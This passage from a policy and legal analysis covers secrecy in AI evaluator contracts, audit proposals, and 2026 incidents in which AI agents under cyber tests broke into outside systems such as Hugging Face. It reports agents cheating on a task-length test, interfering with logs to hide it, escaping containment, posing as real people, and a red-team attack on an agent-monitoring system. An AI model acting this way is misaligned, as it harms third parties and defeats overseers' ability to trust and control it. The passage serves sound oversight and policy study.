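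The argument is weaker still against a legal safe harbour, which does not require a company to keep anyone's account open. A court or another reviewer can examine the researcher's conduct afterwards, and someone who used a model's answers to hurt people would not be protected. Longpre and colleagues argue that such a safe harbour would therefore not enable misuse, though they say the trade-offs need more empirical study.

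Security researchers' usual disclosure rules do not fit every AI test. A company can fix a software flaw within 90 days, and publishing the details then does less harm, but a correct recipe for a nerve agent remains dangerous after the company has fixed the model. A safe harbour for such tests would need stricter rules on storing and sharing the model's answers than the one for ordinary security flaws. With those rules in place, developers would have little reason to keep the option of suing honest testers.

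### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British law gives researchers less protection than American law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. It has no defence for research in the public interest, and British courts have not narrowed it as the US Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA. A researcher who deliberately breaks a model's terms would have to argue that the developer's permission to use the model still applied.

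The government announced a review of the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Researchers will not have that defence unless Parliament changes the law.

If any such defence covers only "vulnerabilities", it could repeat the American problem. It would protect a British researcher who showed that a chatbot leaked bank balances, but might not protect one who showed that it gave accurate advice on growing a dangerous bacterium.

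## Confidentiality agreements and audit laws

An evaluator who tests a model at the developer's invitation avoids most of the risks that independent researchers face. The developer provides the account and has little reason to ban or sue someone for using it as agreed. In return, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what they learn secret. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its own, and METR has described the rules it follows to protect developers' secrets.

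### What an invited evaluator signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that seem to come from more than one contract, because they use different names for the parties. The supplier contract lets evaluators use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they don't reveal confidential information without OpenAI's written permission and if OpenAI approves the text in writing before they publish or disclose it.

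The contract's broad definition of confidential information covers the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the contract, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. The evaluator may use this information only to do the job for OpenAI or to conduct research that OpenAI approves.

The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", and the most informative tests often use versions that the public never gets. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model solves 20% of a set of virology tasks with its refusals in place and 60% without them, and OpenAI then releases only the version with refusals. Another excerpt, apparently from a contract for academic researchers, lets them publish results from the public version without approval but expressly excludes results from any other version. A researcher under that contract could publish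 the 20% figure after the release but would need OpenAI's permission for the 60%.

That contract requires secrecy for two years, or for as long as the information remains a trade secret. The researcher may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts have no exception for someone who wants to warn a regulator or the public about a danger. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may have one.

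OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test in Codex, the company's own coding tool. This is reasonable because a model can look weaker than it is in a bare set-up. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which letting the model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested.

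The same document asks evaluators to report the tools, budget and methods behind a score, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Developers who read that exception broadly could withhold the details readers need to interpret the score.

### Secrecy about the engagement

An evaluator may also have to hide that a test is happening. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename for both the model and its developer, even with colleagues who know which company it is. Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even denying access to a model can reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination.

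METR also limits what its staff can say about AI companies. Staff may compare specific results or point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid general statements, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. A policymaker would probably find such a statement more useful than a single test score, but it could also reveal what METR has seen in unreleased models.

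*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers do not name their evaluators. Readers of the developer's report then cannot ask the evaluator what it tested or whether the developer described the results fairly.

### What developers have removed from reports

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 is one of the few for which an evaluator has listed what it removed. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that METR had cut details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

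When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential material but not alter the conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

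Outsiders cannot fully check some of METR's conclusions about that model. METR tried to measure how long a software task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
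|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. To check this conclusion, a reader needs OpenAI's scores as well as METR's.

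METR had published its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under similar terms. METR judged that model low-risk partly because it saw no important changes in the model's architecture or training incentives, and most readers have no access to that information either.

These terms have not stopped METR from criticising developers. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It gave METR non-public material so that METR could review the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system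 for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Readers cannot tell from published reports how often developers block critical ones, because a blocked report leaves no public trace. If evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 tests and developers block half of those 20 reports, readers see 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, describe a serious problem. If the tests are also secret, readers do not know that 10 reports are missing.

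No public evidence shows that a developer has done this. A public list of completed tests, even without the results, would make it easier to detect.

### How secrecy narrows the test

An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to avoid annoying the developer, both during the test and in the report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models. METR usually needs the developer's help to test the leading American models before release.

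NPR reported in September 2026 that METR had disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of products. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR now has a policy on such conflicts, but any evaluator would struggle to avoid them entirely in a field of a few dozen organisations.

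Other people in the field told NPR that developers set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

SecureBio reduced the scope of its four-day assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The evidence suggests that the reason was a shortage of time rather than a confidentiality clause. The public knows about the reduction because SecureBio filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers testing conditions and conflicts of interest.

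Secrecy can also keep useful people away from a test. Letting only assigned researchers see a model's answers makes leaks less likely, but it also excludes colleagues who would recognise a strange answer. An evaluator who wants a virologist's opinion on a single transcript may first need the developer to approve the virologist, and may decide not to ask if there are only a few days for the whole test.

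Evaluators also need to keep their questions private, because a model trained on them can later score well by remembering the answers. *Position* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator who does not trust the developer may hold back its best questions, which weakens the test. OpenAI says it can arrange to retain no data from a test where necessary. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent.

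Confidentiality can also stop evaluators from applying what they learn at one company to another company's model. Suppose an evaluator invents a way around the safeguards of an unreleased OpenAI model. The method is probably part of the evaluator's confidential work product, so the supplier contract, read literally, would require the evaluator to get OpenAI's permission before trying it on a Google model. Without that permission, Google could release a model with a weakness that its evaluator already knew how to find.

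Brundage and colleagues consider the spread of such lessons one of the main benefits of outside auditing. They also acknowledge that companies worry that a shared auditor could leak their information to competitors.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A transcript with a correct weapons procedure is dangerous whoever publishes it, and some nuclear findings are state secrets that a contract cannot authorize anyone to publish. Competitors would also like to see a model's unpublished reasoning and training details.

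METR itself supports part of the arrangement. It says developers should be able to share technical details with evaluators in confidence, and may reasonably check reports for accidental disclosures. Evaluators can also be targets of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

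If evaluators did not agree to confidentiality, developers could refuse them access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, says its members carry out external assessments "where appropriate", so the decision is largely theirs. An evaluator who was free to publish but had no access before release would have to wait for the public product and test it with its refusals in place.

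These reasons support keeping hazardous details and technical secrets confidential, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding an evaluator's name, the terms of the contract or the overall conclusion. A statement that a model gives expert-level help with a dangerous virus does not explain how to make the virus and reveals little about how the developer built the model. Criminals might learn from it which model to try, but the evaluator could address that risk by withholding the statement until the developer had added safeguards.

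### What the auditing paper proposes

Brundage and colleagues want regular audits to replace tests under one-off private contracts. The auditors would have secure access to non-public information and check a company's claims and safety practices as well as its models. The paper defines four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Usual length | Main evidence | Rough cost |
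|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | Limited tests and the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Evidence that the auditor gathers directly | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to the company's activities | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Evidence that would expose even determined cheating | Several million dollars a year |

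The costs are very uncertain. The paper places the best current work at level 1, calls for the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, and treats levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could still miss a skill that takes sophisticated methods to draw out, or anything the company deliberately hid.

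The paper proposes handling secrecy by giving different readers different versions of the report. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that any summary the company wrote was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions, so the company would no longer make the final decision.

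If a company refuses an auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what the company is withholding, as financial auditors sometimes do.

One proposal for making deeper access acceptable to companies is to use methods from company takeovers, in which buyers examine a rival's secrets in a "clean room". AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. Another method lets the evaluator run private questions on a private model inside protected hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

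A company might sue an auditor over a good-faith finding that hurt its sales or share price, and the lawsuit could ruin the auditor, since most auditors have far less money than the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to refuse the riskiest systems for this reason. They propose a safe harbour for auditors who follow established good practice, but they want legislators to avoid a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

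A new body would oversee the auditors, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at Enron, an American energy company. The proposal also calls for alternatives to letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, a practice that has caused trouble in other industries.

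Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. Their organizations already do outside assessments and might get more work if auditing became routine, but they also know the current contracts better than most critics do. Not every author endorses every proposal.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but NPR notes that it does not require them to hire outsiders to do so. Under Article 78, regulators and others who apply the Act must protect the trade secrets and confidential information they obtain, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

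The Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories promise to use qualified outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, and when they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

Developers send the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators along with their own report on the model, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information.

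The Code also contains a promise resembling a safe harbour. Signatories must give selected outside evaluators free access to monitor a model after its release, and must not take legal or technical action against them for testing it or publishing their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published set no deadline for it to approve publication.

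The promise binds only the developer that makes it, so it does not protect an evaluator from prosecutors or other companies. Developers also set the criteria for choosing evaluators. Because the promise concerns monitoring after release, it does not clearly override an NDA that an evaluator signed for a test before release.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies mainly on what developers disclose about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government power to verify their claims. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to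 publish the evaluators' reports.

The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, unlike readers of a report that a developer edited under a private contract. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the public cannot obtain these summaries through California's public records law.

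The Act forbids a developer to use a contract to silence employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if those employees work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect an outside evaluator who finds the same danger under an NDA, and it gives auditors no immunity from lawsuits. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

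Two other California bills dealt with the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model, but it offered the certifying body no such defence. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that new California laws, signed in the autumn of 2026, create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation can help a buyer avoid an incompetent auditor, but it does not by itself give the public a right to read audits.

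Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits from 2028. Singer and colleagues trace the state's approach to California's Act. A yearly requirement could strengthen auditors, because a developer could no longer respond to unwelcome questions by going without an audit. It could still look for a more agreeable auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standardising audit terms so that companies gain less by switching.

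### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have an independent outside auditor check that their controls work. According to Crowell & Moring, the auditor's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board.

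PYMNTS reports that the Accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. A company's directors could therefore learn that a safeguard had failed without customers or outside researchers finding out. The directors might still act on the report, and an auditor may write more frankly for a small private audience, but the Accord gives outsiders no way to tell whether either has happened.

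The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help them learn from one another's audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that fears such a lawsuit has another reason not to share its audit findings.

The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation.

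## Tests that reached real computer systems in 2026

In several tests in 2026, AI agents got into computers that were not part of the test, which affected people who had not agreed to be involved. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the tests measured their hacking skills.

### The incidents

An OpenAI test caused the best-known incident, an attack on 11–13 July against Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and code. OpenAI covered the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, according to *Senate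 Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that versions of its Claude model had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. The first of these tests was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by the trade publication MeriTalk.

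Google disclosed a similar case of unauthorised access, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, and Meta also had one.

The UK's AI Security Institute gives unreleased models live internet access to measure their hacking skills, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they do not have to escape. In an exercise that the institute reported in August, models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get malicious code into real software and approached real people while posing as other real people. This account comes from *The UK needs better AI governance*, an opinion piece in GlobalCapital that does not mention any lasting damage.

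### Who could be liable

The developer is the most obvious defendant because it built the model and usually decides which safeguards to switch off for a test. OpenAI also ran the test that reached Hugging Face, so it cannot blame a contractor.

When a contractor runs a test on its own computers, it controls the barrier between the agent and the internet. If the contractor left a connection open by mistake, a victim might have a stronger claim against the contractor than against the developer. The developer would be more to blame if it had supplied the faulty test environment or wrongly told the contractor that nothing could get out. A victim can sue both and let the court divide the responsibility.

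Government testers have some protection from lawsuits that companies lack. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence claims, but not to claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. A federal agency could argue that testing a model on the live internet was such a decision. British law has let people sue the Crown for negligence since 1947, so the AI Security Institute has no blanket immunity in Britain. An American victim would find it much harder to sue the institute in an American court.

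No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions in a case about an AI evaluation.

### Why anti-hacking crimes fit poorly

Legislators wrote anti-hacking laws to punish people who break into computers. The main access offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) require intentional access, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised.

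An engineer who starts a test believing that the agents cannot leave a closed network does not intend them to enter Hugging Face. The agents may take hundreds of steps towards a break-in, but a court cannot convict a model, and a model's goals do not automatically count as its owner's. A company normally commits a crime that requires intent through a human employee who had that intent. Proving that the engineer was reckless would not be enough either, because the CFAA punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional unauthorised access.

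But if the engineer learns that the agents are inside a stranger's system and lets the test continue, a prosecutor could argue that any later access was intentional. The AI Security Institute's exercise falls between these cases, because its staff meant to give the models internet access but presumably did not mean for them to target anyone.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent, Liu reports. He urged them to consider strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm regardless of fault, for cases where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. None of the known incidents clearly falls into those categories.

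### What a negligence claim would require

Negligence does not require intent. The victim has to show that the tester owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Ohm listed state negligence and product liability claims among the existing ways to hold companies responsible.

American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. Suppose isolating a test network costs $200,000, and without isolation there is a 2% chance that agents will escape and do $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, five times the cost of isolation, so a tester who doesn't isolate the network is negligent.

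The probability in this formula depends on what a tester could have foreseen. In spring 2026, a developer could still argue that hardly anyone expected agents to leave a test and attack outside computer systems, but by August that argument was no longer plausible for anyone running a hacking test.

A victim would still face practical obstacles. Courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as such a loss. The victim also needs to show how the agents got out, but the tester holds most of the logs.

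### What contracts can shift

A contract between a developer and a contractor can decide which of them finally pays. Either one can give the other an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses if someone sues, but an indemnity cannot transfer a criminal conviction. Hugging Face would not be bound by the promise and could sue either company, which would then try to recover the money from the other.

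An indemnity protects a developer only to the extent that the organisation giving it can pay. If a small nonprofit promised to cover a developer against a $50 million claim, one accident would bankrupt the nonprofit and the developer would recover very little. A cautious nonprofit would turn down the contract, so developers that insist on such terms could find only large firms willing to run hacking tests.

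Confidentiality clauses may also delay a warning. Under OpenAI's published terms, an evaluator whose transcripts showed that an unreleased model had broken into a computer system might need OpenAI's permission to show them to the victim.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

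The complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes one to be accessed. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and introducing a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents.

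The word "knowingly" creates much the same problem as intent does in federal law. LASST tries to overcome it with section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. But this does not establish that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. LASST would still need other evidence, perhaps that staff expected a break-out or ignored signs of one.

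LASST also has to explain why it can sue, since Hugging Face has not joined the case. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. A judge who found that harm too remote could dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

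LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI's agents from accessing outside systems without permission and require the company to change practices that LASST calls unsafe. The ban on unauthorised access would still allow OpenAI to run hacking tests as long as it contained them.

Business Today reports that LASST faults OpenAI for switching off the classifiers that restrict harmful hacking activity, and for then failing to supervise the agents carefully. The first allegation could affect ordinary testing more, because evaluators routinely switch off safeguards. If a court treated this step as careless in itself, the ruling would discourage the tests that reveal the most. The failure to supervise is a better basis for criticism, because a tester can switch off a model's safeguards and still watch it closely.

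No criminal charge or settlement over any of the incidents appears to have become public by early December.

### Official responses

Regulators and legislators began to react in the summer. By early August, Britain's data protection regulator was monitoring the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but had not announced a formal investigation, according to LBC. US legislators proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. A separate bipartisan bill from six House members would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

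On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. According to an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, based on Bloomberg reporting, the FTC laid the groundwork for legal action over product safety (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). The FTC does not seem to have brought a case over a test so far.

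**The senators' bill.** Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the Senate hearing on 30 September at which Painter and Ohm testified. By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a liability bill, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the main terms of their AI Agent Accountability Act:

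- An operator would be liable under parts of the CFAA for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.
- Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

The bill would avoid much of the problem with intent, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at a developer meant to break into a computer. But developers learn what their agents can do by running hacking evaluations, so the bill could give them a reason not to run these tests. The words "had reason to know" weaken that incentive, particularly now that the Hugging Face incident is widely known.

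A contractor would probably count as an operator. One that runs hacking tests could hardly deny knowing that the agent might hack, so it would have to argue that it had not been reckless. MeriTalk mentions no exception for safety testing.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

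In early October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. According to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, the task force's founding document makes AI companies ultimately responsible for the risks their models create.

At its first meeting, the group planned a system for companies to report hacks, security breaches and other problems to the government but did not discuss new laws, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. Shorouk News reports that in October the group warned developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences. The group's head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 October that companies are responsible if their products hack government or private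 websites.

On 16 October, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise them in the National Law Review. Under these practices, testers should assess the risks before a test begins, give agents as little access as possible, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

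The practices also include keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach and being able to shut agents down automatically. After an incident, testers should preserve the evidence and notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits. If a tester tells an agent to hack a practice target and it attacks a stranger, the attack would still count as an incident because it goes beyond the task. If an outsider tricks the agent into the attack with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the action as instructed.

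The document says expressly that it is not legal guidance, but the National Law Review article expects the practices in it to become a benchmark for reasonable care. A victim's lawyer could ask why a tester had skipped a cheap precaution that three federal agencies recommend. A tester that had followed all ten practices would have a good defense against a negligence claim. The article also advises companies to check whether their contract terms on notice, confidentiality and indemnity are consistent with the practices.

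On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force on AI, which will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force as focusing on foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Prosecutors should notify the task force before bringing AI-related charges if it asks them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Evaluators could learn from the guidance when the department would treat an agent's escape as a crime, but the guidance would not prevent private lawsuits.

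The Super Intelligence Force met again on 12 November and advised regulators to be more lenient with companies over cyber incidents for at least 12 months. Press accounts disagree about which companies it meant. Shorouk News, relying on Bloomberg's account from an unnamed official, describes the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

The better evidence suggests that the relief is for organisations harmed by AI-powered attacks. Uren (2026) describes it this way in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* and quotes the task force's public statement of 13 November. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The broadcaster CNA reports that officials discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks without fear of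 legal consequences.

On this reading, the advice could benefit Hugging Face but not OpenAI, at least for damage that OpenAI's own agents caused. Some of the confusion may arise because both are AI companies. The advice also doesn't affect private lawsuits, and agencies don't have to follow it.

The British government announced on 12 October that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The government will also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

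### Did testing shrink?

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in July 2026 and later resumed them. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after another agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

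Safety concerns alone are enough to explain these decisions. A tester that has just learned that agents can escape should stop until it has fixed the problem, even if nobody can sue. The timing also supports this explanation. Anthropic halted its tests before LASST's lawsuit and the senators' bill, and no official had offered testers legal protection by the end of August. If liability had been Anthropic's main worry, it would have had little reason to resume when it did.

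But fear of lawsuits could have contributed. Anthropic already knew in July that its models had entered three companies' systems, and it did not need a lawsuit against OpenAI to see that those companies might sue. Better containment reduces both the danger and the legal risk, so either concern could have been a reason for it. Anthropic's internal discussions might show which mattered more, but they are not public.

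It is also hard to tell whether the resumed evaluations were as demanding as the earlier ones. There appears to be no published count of cyber evaluations before and after July. Even a count would not show whether a developer had replaced realistic targets with simpler ones, or whether a small evaluator had quietly stopped taking hacking work.

### Does liability make testing safer or rarer?

Hawley told the hearing that developers would take more care in training their agents if they knew they would be liable for the results, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The argument is strong in the case of Hugging Face, because OpenAI chose how to run the test and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A tester that doesn't pay for such damage has too little reason to spend money preventing it.

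Different kinds of liability affect the amount of testing differently. In the earlier example, isolating the network costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to, say, 0.2%, so the expected harm falls from $1 million to $100,000. Suppose also that the test is worth $250,000 to the developer and another $500,000 to the public.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected gain | Net gain to everyone |
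|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs the test without isolation | $250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Liability for negligence | Isolates the network and runs the test | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Strict liability | Drops the test | $0 | $0 |

Under the negligence rule, the developer isolates the network and does not have to pay for the small risk that remains. Under strict liability, it pays for that risk too, which turns its $50,000 gain into a $50,000 loss, so it drops a test that would have benefited the public. With other numbers the developer would still run the test, but strict liability always gives it less reason to run a careful test than negligence does. Ohm's proposal avoids some of this problem because it covers only the worst kinds of harm.

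Isolation may also make a test less realistic, a drawback the table omits. A model may perform differently on a simulated network than on the real internet. This is a reason to build better simulations, but it hardly justifies testing an agent on people who have not agreed to take part.

Critics of liability also worry about late reporting. CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed break-outs weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Embarrassment or fear of lawsuits could explain some of the delay, but sometimes the company did not know about the break-out. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company could miss such an attack if agents interfered with logs, as Painter testified they had.

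The Super Intelligence Force accepted the argument about reporting in the case of companies that suffer attacks, warning in its November statement that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". Testers might keep quiet for the same reason, but they have a weaker claim to leniency because they decide when to run an agent and how well to contain it. A company with last year's defences did not create the attack it suffered.

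Congress could protect a tester's report without excusing the damage. For example, a regulator could reduce a developer's penalty if it reported an escape within days, while the victim kept the right to claim its losses. The developer would have a reason to report quickly and would still have to pay if it had been careless. This would work best for escapes that the developer expects others to discover. If nobody else is likely to notice an escape, staying silent could still be cheaper, because the victim would learn from the report whom to sue.

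## When a company's own test results can be used against it

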